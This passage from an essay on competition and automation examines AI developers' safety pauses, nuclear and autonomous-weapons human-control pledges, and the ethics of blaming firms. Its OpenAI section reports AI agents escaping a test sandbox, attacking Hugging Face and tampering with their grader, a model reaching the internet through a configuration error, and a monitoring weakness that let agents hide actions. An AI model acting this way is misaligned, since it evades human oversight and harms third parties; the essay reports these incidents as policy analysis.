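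### Whether refusing will stay affordable

If adoption continues at the pace of the year to October 2026, half of American firms will be using AI in about another three years. But what a firm loses by refusing depends on what its own rivals do, which may be among the large firms that are moving faster, and on how well they use the technology. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which draws on data from business users of ChatGPT, describes adoption as only the beginning of deployment, because firms still have to learn where AI fits into their work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) similarly suggests that effects have been modest partly because organisations take time to change. During that time, a refuser's rivals are paying for consultants, training and failed projects. Afterwards, they may be able to cut their prices, as Marx's manufacturer did.

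An insurer that is comfortable today could therefore be in serious difficulty in three years without changing anything. Its managers would be wrong to say now that they are forced to automate, but they might have good reason to keep some money in reserve, or to ask for a rule that binds their competitors while they can still wait for one.

Refusing could also become easier as other firms automate. In the ten-firm market, a firm that kept people in charge did best when few others did the same, because it then had more of the customers who insisted on people. There is a little evidence that such customers exist. PYMNTS found that 23 per cent of small businesses had gained customers who specifically wanted a person to do the work, and that 14 per cent were being paid to repair what AI had produced.

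## What happened when AI developers held back

In the summer and autumn of 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, stopped some of its work for safety reasons. Earlier that year its rival Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had withdrawn a promise to pause unilaterally. OpenAI's pauses differ from a refusal to automate, because stopping a model's training for two weeks doesn't put people back in charge of anything. But a developer that pauses alone takes much the same risk as an insurer that keeps its human adjusters, because its rivals may get ahead and stay there. The pauses are therefore some evidence of how much one competitor can hold back without falling permanently behind.

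### Anthropic's conditional promise

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe this as a commitment to pause. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that promise with one that depends on what other developers do.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change by a collective action problem, of which the prisoner's dilemma is one kind. If a careful developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The world might then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic said in February that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for, and it did not claim that competition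 had already forced it to do anything.

Anthropic (2026) gave more reasons in its announcement. Its tests had been less clear than it had hoped. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they posed little risk, but these results did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials did not settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. Anthropic therefore had a weak case for asking others to act, at a time when American politicians cared more about growth and competitiveness than about safety. It also thought that a single company might find the strictest safeguards impossible, citing a report by the research organisation RAND which judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

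That last reason is weaker than it looks, because a company that has promised not to train a model without certain safeguards, and cannot provide them, can keep its promise by not training the model. By its own account, Anthropic could not both meet the standard and stay in the race. An executive told *TIME*, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that it did not make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". That is a claim that stopping would put Anthropic at a disadvantage, and so that it was forced to continue, not that it was unable to stop.

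Anthropic had also shown that it could do a good deal alone. In May 2025 it introduced the safeguards for its existing models, at what it called reasonable cost, and under the new policy it plans to maintain or improve them whatever its rivals do.

Anthropic's new commitments about delay concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. If Anthropic has such a model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. But it will delay only while it believes it has a significant lead, which only one developer can have. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument, Anthropic will match their safeguards, and delay if it has to. If only one competitor finds a better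 safeguard that Anthropic could adopt as easily, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay.

Anthropic has made no promise to delay if it is level with its rivals and one of them is careless, even though this is surely the most likely situation in a close race. In July Anthropic released version 3.4 of the policy, which still has an appendix of commitments about competitors.

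The promise to match others would not help much even if everyone made it. Imagine five equally advanced developers that have all made the promise but lack good safeguards. Each would be prepared to hold back if the others did, but it sees no evidence that the other four have contained the risk, so it carries on. If four of them did have good safeguards, the fifth would have to catch up or wait. The promise could therefore maintain a high standard but not create one. Even then, a careless sixth developer that had not made the promise would release all five from it.

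### What OpenAI stopped

Five months later a competitor, OpenAI, did stop, for reasons of its own. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) says that it had paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after seeing kinds of failure that its tests had not caught. That month OpenAI also learned that AI agents had escaped from the closed environment of a hacking test, about 1,200 of them according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Hundreds of these agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to interfere with the system that was grading them.

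OpenAI described what it did next in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). Much of this concerned reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company on how long that pause lasted.

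| What OpenAI held back | For how long | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Running its most advanced models in research clusters where they could execute code or reach the internet | Restored in part "fairly quickly" after the July attack | To make the environment secure |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | To strengthen research environments and extend monitoring |
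| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | To gather more evidence that training would be safe |
| Many training and testing jobs for Astra, a new model | Still paused on 18 August | The work had to meet stricter security standards first |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days, to 1 October | A model had reached the internet in September |

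OpenAI also delayed the release of Astra because of its skill at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading AI company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It also said it would release the model soon with stronger safeguards. By the middle of the month, a limited set of users had access.

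These events show that OpenAI was free to stop for some weeks, in the sense that it tried and succeeded while its competitors carried on. They are weaker evidence of whether it could slow down merely because AI in general was moving too fast, since a company whose agents have broken into somebody else's computers has its own reasons to stop, whatever its competitors are doing. Surviving one short pause also does not show that a company could keep holding back while its competitors continued.

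The two pauses with known lengths lasted 25 days in total. A developer that lost 25 days of training every quarter would lose 100 a year, and nothing that happened in 2026 shows whether a company could withstand that for long.

Some of the new safeguards are more informative because OpenAI has to keep paying for them. It estimated that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing used by the work it monitors. This is a continuing expense, like the wages of the insurer's adjusters, and it puts a developer at a disadvantage to rivals that don't monitor their models in this way.

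Monitoring also keeps people in charge to some extent. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is much better than the adjuster's 48 seconds per claim, because work stops when people are unsure, while she would probably approve the claim. But software determines what the teams see, and while OpenAI was slowing its research, it was also handing more of the checking to machines. It expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models.

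### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic, its closest rival, had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. Axios added that this could put the two companies on different release schedules for their models while both were preparing for expected stock-market launches.

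The effect on sales is harder to judge. Customers pay for models that a company has already trained, so a developer that stops training may not lose any sales until its next model comes out late. OpenAI also had Astra ready to sell. A company with no new model ready might find even a one-month pause expensive.

### Calls to slow down together

During the summer, many people in the industry asked for a way to slow down jointly. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signers wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development, but did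 not ask anyone to slow down yet.

Several signers added comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". He may well be right, but being unwilling is different from being unable, as Estlund's example of Bill and his rubbish shows. John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed because the statement would help to create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Each company would know that the others saw the need, and would know that the others knew this too. The strangers on the stairs lack this knowledge. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the arrangements before the government got involved. OpenAI supported the effort as a company, but its statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, referred to a need to pace "at some point in the future".

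In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called for AI developers to take enough time to make their models safe, and for outsiders to confirm that they had done so. He did not want companies to stop training altogether. He argued that the time to slow down had come because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage if it were more capable. Similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and he thought every leading developer should act as if the attack had been its own. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones.

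He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives independent evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone, but did not promise to slow down by a fixed amount if nobody else did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and said that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, he added a day later that companies did not need to wait for legislation, or for an exemption from competition law, to start work on safety. Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also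 agreed that a slower pace was needed, but others in the industry, such as David Sacks, questioned Amodei's motives. Altman was right that companies can start alone, as OpenAI had. An agreement would be less necessary if every company delayed whenever its own model was unsafe, but a company in a close race has a reason to decide that its model is safe enough.

Whether evaluators would be enough depends on what the companies want. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) assumes in its title that each company would most like to race ahead while the others slow down. Suppose two developers each value a joint slowdown at 3, a race at 1, and slowing down alone at 0. If each valued racing ahead alone at 4, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma and would need penalties, because each would break an agreement even if it were certain the other would keep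 it. But perhaps each values racing ahead alone at only 2, because it also fears what its own model might do. Then each would prefer to slow down as long as it could be sure the other would too, and evaluators who could see inside both companies might be all they needed.

The leaders' public statements suggest the second case, though such statements are easy to make. Outside inspection does seem to find problems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the fixes.

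Critics asked what Amodei's company, Anthropic, stood to gain. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A joint slowdown would suit the leader, because rivals would find it harder to catch up. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that large companies could afford to follow the new rules and new companies could not. These are good reasons not to let Anthropic write the rules, but they do not show that it was wrong about the danger. Children in the Staffordshire potteries were working too long, even though the potters who asked for a law also wanted protection from cheaper competitors.

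Amodei did not expect voluntary agreement to be enough. In a passage the same critic quotes, he wrote that regulation was the most effective method because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the legislation he proposed in a second essay later that year included a speed limit to prevent AI from taking over all of its own development. With such a limit, a US developer would no longer have to guess whether its American rivals were slowing down, but it would still have to guess about those abroad.

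## Whether states can keep humans in control of weapons

A government can make its own AI developers slow down together, but nobody can do the same to governments that are arming against each other. Officials who want to automate a weapon often argue, like the insurer's managers, that the enemy will do it anyway. This argument is much weaker for automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons than for building conventional weapons that choose their own targets.

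### What the nuclear powers have promised

In August 2022, in a paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes the paper along with similar statements by other states.

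China joined the United States in a narrower statement on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's summary included the same point.

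The two promises cover different things. Suppose software monitoring satellite data concludes that an attack is under way and recommends a response, and a president then gives the order. A human has made the decision, as the US-Chinese statement requires. But it is doubtful that people controlled every action critical to informing that decision, as the three Western powers promised.

Neither promise is a treaty, and a government could drop either without breaking the law. The US Congress did put a version into its defence act for 2025, which requires "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. But Congress wrote it as a statement of policy, and it applies only to the United States.

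The American promise to keep a human "in the loop", made in Biden's 2022 nuclear review, has survived a change of president. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*, the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, told senators in March 2026 that he planned no new review of nuclear policy because the one from 2018 was good enough. That left some doubt about the 2022 pledge, but in May the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases". On the Pentagon's definition, a person is in the loop if a weapon cannot attack a target until she has selected and authorised it, and only "on the loop" if she can stop an attack that would otherwise go ahead.

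Russia, India and Pakistan have also endorsed human control of nuclear weapons in some form. Israel and North Korea, the other two nuclear-armed states, are not on the Arms Control Association's list. In July 2026 the Association found no agreed definitions and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to enforce the principle. The NPT conference that spring had ended without consensus and, according to the Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026), failed to address AI in nuclear weapons.

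In December 2025, the UN General Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command systems in *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, but it cannot enforce this. According to Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution, because they thought its vague language might restrict military development. If that is right, these states prefer promises they have worded themselves.

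### Why a state can afford to keep its promise

A state deters a nuclear attack by being able to strike back. Suppose it has 200 missiles, many of them hidden at sea, and its enemy could destroy at most 150 in a surprise attack. The remaining 50 could do terrible damage whether the president ordered their use ten minutes later or the next morning. Automating the order would save time the state does not need, and might start a nuclear war by mistake.

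The state also would not have to automate just because its enemy had. An insurer loses customers when its rivals automate, but the 50 missiles would survive whether or not the enemy automated. The enemy's software might launch in error, but the state would not reduce that danger by automating its own launch decision.

A state with 20 missiles at a single base is in a worse position, since it could lose them all within minutes and might want to launch very quickly. But it could still hide or disperse its missiles, or authorise several officers to order a reply if the president were dead. These measures cost money and have their own dangers, but a government that could take them would find it hard to show that it was forced to automate.

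The Arms Control Association believes that the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT could freeze their launchers at present numbers and still deter an attack. Russia and the United States each have fewer than 800, China has about 550, and Britain and France have about 96 between them. The Association was arguing for a freeze rather than against automation, and a large arsenal helps a slow decision-maker only if enough of it would survive an attack. But if these states can deter one another with the forces they have, each could leave the launch decision to people, and all five could do so at once. A state outside the group that automated its launch decisions would make the world more dangerous, but it would not put the five at a greater disadvantage for refusing to automate theirs.

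States can all have a person give the order, but it is harder to ensure that this person has the knowledge and time that human control requires. The European Leadership Network (2025), a security think tank, reports that the same five powers are considering AI for their nuclear operations, partly to avoid falling behind adversaries. Some of these uses could affect nuclear decisions indirectly. The General Assembly warned that AI could distort the information that leaders receive and leave them less time to respond. Competition may therefore reduce what a leader knows when she gives the order. A president with two minutes to act on an alarm she cannot check would be in much the same position as the adjuster with 48 seconds per claim.

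### Speed, numbers and jamming

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. Militaries have three main reasons to want such weapons. First, a missile approaching a ship may leave the crew only seconds to respond. Second, an attack may involve more targets than people can check. Suppose an operator needs 20 seconds for each incoming drone. If 900 drones arrive over an hour, five operators could just manage, but if they all arrive within a minute, the same work would take 300 operators. Third, a person who steers a weapon from a distance needs a radio or satellite link, which the enemy may jam.

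The need for speed and numbers gives an army more reason to automate when its enemy has done so. But jamming is a reason to automate even if people control every weapon on both sides, because each army can still jam the other's drones. An agreement to keep humans in control would therefore remove only some of the reasons to automate.

The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reports that disruptions in satellite support for Ukraine's drones had hurt the country, and that SpaceX had intermittently throttled its military satellite service. An army that depends on satellite links has a reason to want drones that work without them, though it could also look for a more reliable supplier.

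Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that weapons with autonomous capabilities have raised concerns in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. These weapons vary in how much they leave humans to decide. A pilot may choose the vehicle that a drone follows, or the drone may search a district and select a target itself. The use of such weapons therefore does not show that armies have given up human control, let alone that an army that kept it would have lost.

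The case for automation also varies with the target. A ship's crew may have no time to consider how to respond to an approaching missile, but soldiers can often wait for someone to decide whether to attack a man crossing a field. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

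### Who is willing to be bound

States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. At their conference in Geneva in November 2026, about 100 states wanted legally binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings.

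On 21 November, the members agreed to give a group of experts two years to develop an international instrument. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Anews quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement". The Red Cross regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. A month earlier, 163 states in a committee of the General Assembly had called for negotiations.

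At a summit in Spain in February, 35 of more than 80 participating countries signed a non-binding declaration on responsible military AI, and some governments refused, according to Gamereactor's *United States and China refuse to sign international military AI declaration*. Officials there feared that if their countries limited themselves, they would fall behind rivals that did not.

| State | Nuclear launch | Autonomous weapons in 2026 |
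|---|---|---|
| United States | Promises a human in the loop | Declined the February declaration and opposed binding rules |
| Russia | Says that human judgement is decisive | Opposed binding rules |
| China | Affirms human control over the decision | Declined the February declaration |
| Britain and France | Promise human control and involvement | Signed the February declaration |
| Ukraine | Has no nuclear weapons | Signed the February declaration and was open to a binding protocol |

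LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reports that Ukraine was open to a rule limiting autonomous weapons, even while fighting an invasion. A country in that position has a better claim than most that it cannot safely refuse automation alone. Ukraine may have been open to the rule because it would also bind Russia.

The United States is under less immediate threat and is less willing to be bound. SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that the US supports "human control" for nuclear decisions but only "human judgement" over the use of force with conventional weapons. A commander could use her judgement to release a hundred drones without controlling what each one attacks. In September the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed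 AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*). Two Senate bills meant to preserve human judgement and accountability in the US armed forces had not passed by late November.

Russia calls human control of weapons an important constraint but objects to putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the law does not define the phrase. The lack of a definition is a reasonable objection to the phrase and a good reason to negotiate one.

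Whether a single state could refuse to automate these weapons depends on its enemies. Panama could probably refuse without much risk to its security. Ukraine could insist that a person approve every attack, but if it lost cities as a result, few people would call that an acceptable alternative. All states could refuse together, since human delay would not put an army at a disadvantage if its enemy had the same delay, and jamming would hamper both sides. Refusal therefore depends mostly on joint restraint.

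A state that didn't join in this restraint could defeat it in some places, but not everywhere. In the ten-firm market, one automated company could undercut every other firm, whereas a Russian drone threatens Russia's neighbours far more than New Zealand. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports suggestions that states should be ready to consider a process outside the convention, where no single country could block it. Most members might give up little under such a treaty, but those with a hostile outsider across the border would give up a great deal. They would also have to worry that other members might cheat. States can count one another's missile launchers from a distance, but a software update might remove a drone pilot's role without changing anything an inspector could see from outside.

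### How states differ from firms

Defeat in war can be an unacceptable alternative for a country in a way that bankruptcy often is not for a firm. An insurer that cannot compete can pay its claims and close, and its shareholders can sell before it does. A country's people have no shares to sell, and they cannot all move elsewhere if it loses a war. They bear the loss even though most of them had no say in choosing its weapons.

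But states also survive being weaker than their rivals. A firm with twice its competitors' costs will probably close, while many countries live beside much stronger neighbours for generations because allies protect them or nobody wants to invade. A defence minister who says that his country must automate therefore has to show more than that its army would otherwise be weaker than a rival's.

The Staffordshire potters could ask Parliament to bind their competitors, but no higher authority can bind rival states, so a government must persuade its enemy to accept the rule. In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Donald Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that nuclear war must never be fought. Putin then said that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

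### The US-Chinese dialogue

Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA, in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. Such a channel could stop one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it does not require either to limit its use of AI in weapons.

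After the September summit, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and led China by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He treated that lead as a reason to refuse a joint slowdown, whereas Amodei's critics had suspected Amodei of wanting one because his company was ahead.

In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the US-China dialogue on AI had begun and would cover ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed not to launch any major military operation without a human being involved. He told CNBC that this had "nothing to do with competition", as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military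 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports.

NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that, as of 20 November, the United States had not published its own account of the meeting. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, in which Xi asked more generally that AI always remain under human control. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and they still had to decide which operations were major.

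Bessent may be right that competition does not prevent this agreement, since neither government has much to gain by letting software start a war. But a general could personally order an offensive and leave every later choice of target to machines without breaking the agreement as Bessent described it. Those later choices are where speed, numbers and jamming put a military at a disadvantage if it keeps humans in control.

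## Whether competition excuses a firm that automates

When managers say that competition left them no choice, they usually mean that nobody should blame them. Cohen's idea of collective unfreedom seems to give them an argument:

1. Competing firms are collectively unfree to keep people in charge.
2. Nobody is to blame for what they were not free to avoid.
3. Therefore no firm is to blame for automating.

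Where joint restraint would work, all the firms could refuse together, so the claim of collective unfreedom is false. But the argument that competition excuses each firm also fails where the claim is true. Take the twenty insurers of whom at most three could keep their adjusters, and suppose that all twenty have automated. It was unavoidable that at least seventeen would automate, and perhaps nobody is to blame for that. But no insurer kept its adjusters, so any that could have been one of the three was free to keep them. The argument commits the fallacy of division by treating what the firms could not all do as something that none of them could do.

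If three insurers had taken the places, each of the other seventeen could offer a much better excuse, that it would have closed if it had kept its adjusters. But that excuse depends on the firm's own position, which an accountant could check, and the industry's collective unfreedom does not strengthen it.

The claim about blame is doubtful too. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described people who decide to do something for their own reasons and then receive a threat that would have made them do it anyway. Since the threat did not affect what they did, they seem as much to blame as they would have been without it. Similarly, an insurer's board that votes in January to automate so that it can pay a larger dividend can hardly excuse the vote by pointing out that its rivals cut their premiums in March.

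A critic of the insurers might make the opposite argument:

1. Each firm was free to keep people in charge.
2. Whoever was free to avoid something is to blame for it.
3. Therefore each firm is to blame for the whole result.

Suppose each insurer's software wrongly rejects 1,000 more claims a year than its adjusters did, or 20,000 across the industry. An insurer that kept its adjusters would have prevented about 1,000 of these, and the other 19,000 claimants would have been no better off. The critic wrongly infers what all the insurers could do from what each could do. An insurer can be free to avoid its own part in a result without being free to avoid the result.

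People who produce a result together can sometimes each be fully to blame for it. If two men agree to push a car off a cliff, each is to blame for the loss of the whole car. But the insurers had no such plan. Any one of them, however, could have prevented one result alone, that a customer who wants a person to judge her claim cannot find one anywhere. The critic may blame each insurer for that if it could have afforded to refuse.

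### Justification and excuse

Even a firm that was free to refuse might have a good defence. According to Silver and Garofalo's *Excusing Corporate Wrongdoing and The State of Nature*, someone with a justification has not acted wrongly, while someone with an excuse has acted wrongly but should not be blamed. A surgeon who cuts a patient open to remove a tumour has a justification. A nurse who gives the wrong drug because the manufacturer mislabelled the bottle has an excuse.

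The difference between a justification and an excuse matters to the people a firm has harmed. If an insurer was justified in letting software decide claims, a claimant may have little to complain about beyond the error in her own case. If the insurer only had an excuse, it wronged her and may owe her an apology and compensation, even though we should not blame it. An excuse also gives the firm no reason to carry on once the competitive pressure has gone.

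A firm that automates often has nothing to excuse. An insurer that uses software to sort its post, for example, has done nothing wrong. The question of whether competition excuses a firm arises only when its automation wrongs somebody, for instance because nobody with the time and knowledge to correct a mistake will review a rejected claim.

### What competition permits

Joseph Heath, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, thinks that competition permits many actions that would be wrong elsewhere. For example, a shopkeeper may try to take all of her neighbour's customers, though she may not take his property. Heath explains in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* that a competitive market is a prisoner's dilemma that society maintains on purpose. Sellers would earn more if none of them cut prices, but buyers gain when they do.

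Heath compares this with athletics. When one runner starts to train three hours a day, the others have to do the same, and the most talented may still win. They are all more tired, but spectators see better races, and training is usually good for the runners' health. Steroids put the same pressure on rivals but damage athletes' health in the long run. Heath concludes that to tell good competition from bad, we have to ask whether the rules confine competitors to methods that benefit other people, not what the competitors intend, since they all intend to win.

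For the same reason, he holds that managers may pursue profit but should not exploit market failures, such as a buyer's ignorance of what she is buying. If an insurer's software decides claims as well as its adjusters did and costs less, automating is like training. But few customers can find out how an insurer will treat a disputed claim before they buy a policy. An insurer is more like the runner on steroids if it saves money by rejecting valid claims and relies on customers not to notice until they suffer a loss.

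Endörfer and Larue (2022), in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, object that this approach permits severe harm even when no market has failed. In their example, Ann grows red apples and has no savings. When blue apples come into fashion, the price of red ones collapses and she starves, while Bob, who grows blue ones, prospers. Nobody deceived Ann or polluted her orchard, so Bob broke none of Heath's rules. An adjuster who loses her job to software could be in Ann's position, although unemployment benefit would reduce her loss. Heath could answer that the state should use taxes to support Ann. Endörfer and Larue reply that Bob might then lose more in tax than he gained from the market, which would undermine Heath's claim that markets benefit everyone.

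Another critic, Baily (2024), argues in *Reconciling Traditional Morality and the Morality of Competition* that ordinary morality already allows competitive acts and that competition has no separate morality. This dispute matters less for the insurers than it may seem to, because ordinary morality also distinguishes between winning customers with a cheaper service and winning them by misleading them.

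Heath's rule is harder to follow when a market has failed in more than one way. Bennett (2022), in *Managerial Discretion, Market Failure and Democracy*, gives the example of oil. A cartel pushes the price too high, but leaving climate damage out of the price pushes it too low. A producer that left the cartel for ethical reasons might therefore make things worse. Likewise, a pact between insurers to keep their adjusters would raise premiums, but might protect customers from a risk they cannot see. Bennett thinks managers who face such conflicts should seek democratic guidance, including from public debate, instead of settling them alone.

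Heath's later article, "But Everyone Else Is Doing It" (2018), is about firms that do wrong because their competitors do. Silver and Garofalo report his example of American pulp and paper companies, which around 2009 could profit from a regulatory loophole by burning more fossil fuel. They knew this harmed the environment, but did it to avoid bankruptcy. Heath thinks competition can excuse a firm in this position, but only if it has lobbied for rules that would have stopped it from acting wrongly.

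### A bank chairman's defence

Silver and Garofalo begin with Dermot Gleeson, a former chairman of Allied Irish Banks, which critics blamed for lending too much to property developers before the crash of 2008. He told an Irish parliamentary inquiry in 2015 that no bank could have stopped the bubble. If his bank had stopped lending, he said, its competitors would have met its customers' demands within a week, because "the competition was so fierce".

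Gleeson was probably right that his bank could not have stopped the bubble. That answers anyone who blames the bank for the whole crash, but not someone who blames it for its own reckless loans. He also said that halting lending would have damaged the bank less than the crash did. If so, refusing to lend was the better course even for the bank, and competition did not force it to lend. His best excuse is that nobody at the bank saw the crash coming. Whether that ignorance excuses the bank depends on whether a careful banker would have seen it.

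Silver and Garofalo try to find out when competition itself could excuse a firm. They start from Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who described life without a common authority as a war of all against all. Hobbes thought that people in this "state of nature" should want peace, but need not keep its rules when doing so would make them prey to others. Silver and Garofalo derive two conditions for an excuse:

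- The agent has no assurance that others will follow the norms that protect it.
- It has to break a norm to protect its vital interests, meaning what it needs to survive and flourish.

They argue that most people who work for a firm cannot use this excuse, because the state protects their vital interests. A manager whose company fails may lose her job, but in a country with decent benefits she will not go hungry. If her employer threatens to dismiss her, she may have the separate excuse of duress. The firm has no similar protection against failure. The state will stop a rival from burning down the firm's offices, but not from taking all its customers, and it often encourages rivals to try.

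A firm can therefore meet both conditions, but Silver and Garofalo point out that its survival must also matter morally. Many philosophers who think companies can be blameworthy deny that they have morally important interests, because companies cannot suffer. On that view, an insurer cannot excuse wronging its claimants by saying that it would otherwise have ceased to exist. It cannot easily excuse itself by appealing to the interests of its shareholders and staff either, because bankruptcy does not usually threaten their vital interests.

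This result is odd if hundreds of people depend on the firm. A bankruptcy that closes a town's only large employer can do real damage even if no one goes hungry, and managers who wanted to prevent it would not be showing contempt for their customers. It seems better to count people's losses according to how serious they are, and to give the company's own survival little or no additional weight.

For readers who do think that a firm's survival matters in itself, Silver and Garofalo propose that a firm has an excuse if it could avoid a competitive disadvantage only by acting wrongly. The disadvantage must be substantial and remain after counting the firm's other advantages. This standard still looks too generous. The insurer that would earn £7 million instead of £10 million if it refused to automate is at a substantial disadvantage, but it could stay in business for decades. If the excuse is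 meant to protect survival, the firm should have to show that its survival was at risk.

Silver and Garofalo add that the public may have no standing to blame firms, even those without an excuse, because most of us would have done the same and because we set up the competition. That argument may work against a legislator who voted for the market's rules, but it is a weaker reply to a claimant whose valid claim the software rejected, even if she chose the cheapest policy.

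### Who went first

In *When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification?* (1991), Ronald Green treats the behaviour of competitors as a possible justification, which would mean that a firm that follows them does nothing wrong. He proposes five conditions for judging such cases. One is that refusing would cause the firm unavoidable harm, such as going out of business. Another is that refusing would unavoidably harm other people more. He also asks whether the firm's conduct, treated as a public rule, would encourage or discourage bad conduct by others.

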